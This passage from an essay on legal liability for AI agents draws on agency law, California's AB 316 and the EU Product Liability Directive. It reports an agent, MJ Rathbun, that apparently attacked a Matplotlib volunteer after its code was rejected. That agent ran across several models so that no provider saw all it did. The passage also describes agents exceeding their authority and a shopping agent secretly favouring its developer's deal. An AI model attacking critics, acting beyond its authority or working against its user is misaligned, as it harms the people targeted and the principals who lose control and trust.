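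Tesla could disable rolling stops in every car, but no company had that kind of control over the agent MJ Rathbun. It ran on a machine its operator controlled, and he used several models so that no single provider could see everything it did. Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold those owners liable, and require platforms to enforce all this.

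### Who is liable for a chosen setting

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare AI agents with people who act for someone else, called the principal in law. A human agent has authority to do what the principal asks and whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Suppose the principal allows $100 for sending a document overnight. The agent may choose the courier, but if he spends $150 without authority, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself. A software agent has no money and does not fear penalties. When it exceeds its authority, the law has to assign the loss to a person or a company.

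The user is the obvious person to hold responsible when he chose a setting whose effects were clear. A driver who selects Mad Max has asked for a faster car and cannot easily claim that its speed surprised him. MJ Rathbun's operator can more plausibly argue that he never authorised an attack, but he had told the agent to publish and to answer criticism without consulting him. He could be at fault for not supervising the agent even if he never wanted the result.

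Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm. An injured person would therefore still need evidence about the setting and its effects, and the user or the developer usually holds that evidence.

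Developers have more influence over the available settings than any single user, and the rolling-stop recall shows that a user's consent does not make an unsafe option acceptable. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a driving profile makes a car defective and someone is injured, the manufacturer may have to pay even if it was not negligent. But the directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, not reputational harm or a few minutes' delay. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the makers of some agents could avoid liability under it.

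Agency law complicates the case for altruistic settings, because a human agent owes the principal loyalty. Riedl and Desai's example is a shopping agent that buys an item for $450 instead of $425 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. A developer who secretly gave strangers more weight than the user had chosen would have better motives, but the user would also be worse off because of a preference he didn't know about. A published limit avoids most of this problem, since the user can consider it before choosing the agent. Loyalty does not require the agent to break the law for the user, because a principal cannot authorise an illegal act.

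Whoever runs the shared system could also be liable for admitting a harmful agent. Holding Matplotlib liable would make little sense, since its volunteers rejected the agent's code and one of them was the victim. GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, had more power to act, but it could hardly have predicted the attack from the agent's proposal to speed up code. It would be fairer to hold a platform liable for neglecting specific duties, such as verifying who owns an agent and responding to complaints about it.

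Identifying the owner matters most for people in Shambaugh's position. Riedl and Desai point out that agency law encourages agents to disclose whom they represent, so that others can decide whether to deal with that person and know whom to hold responsible. They argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to this. If the person who configured the agent remained anonymous, the victim could have no one to sue, even if an Agent Card named the software's provider. A platform could verify that person's identity when the agent joins and disclose it only under a court order.
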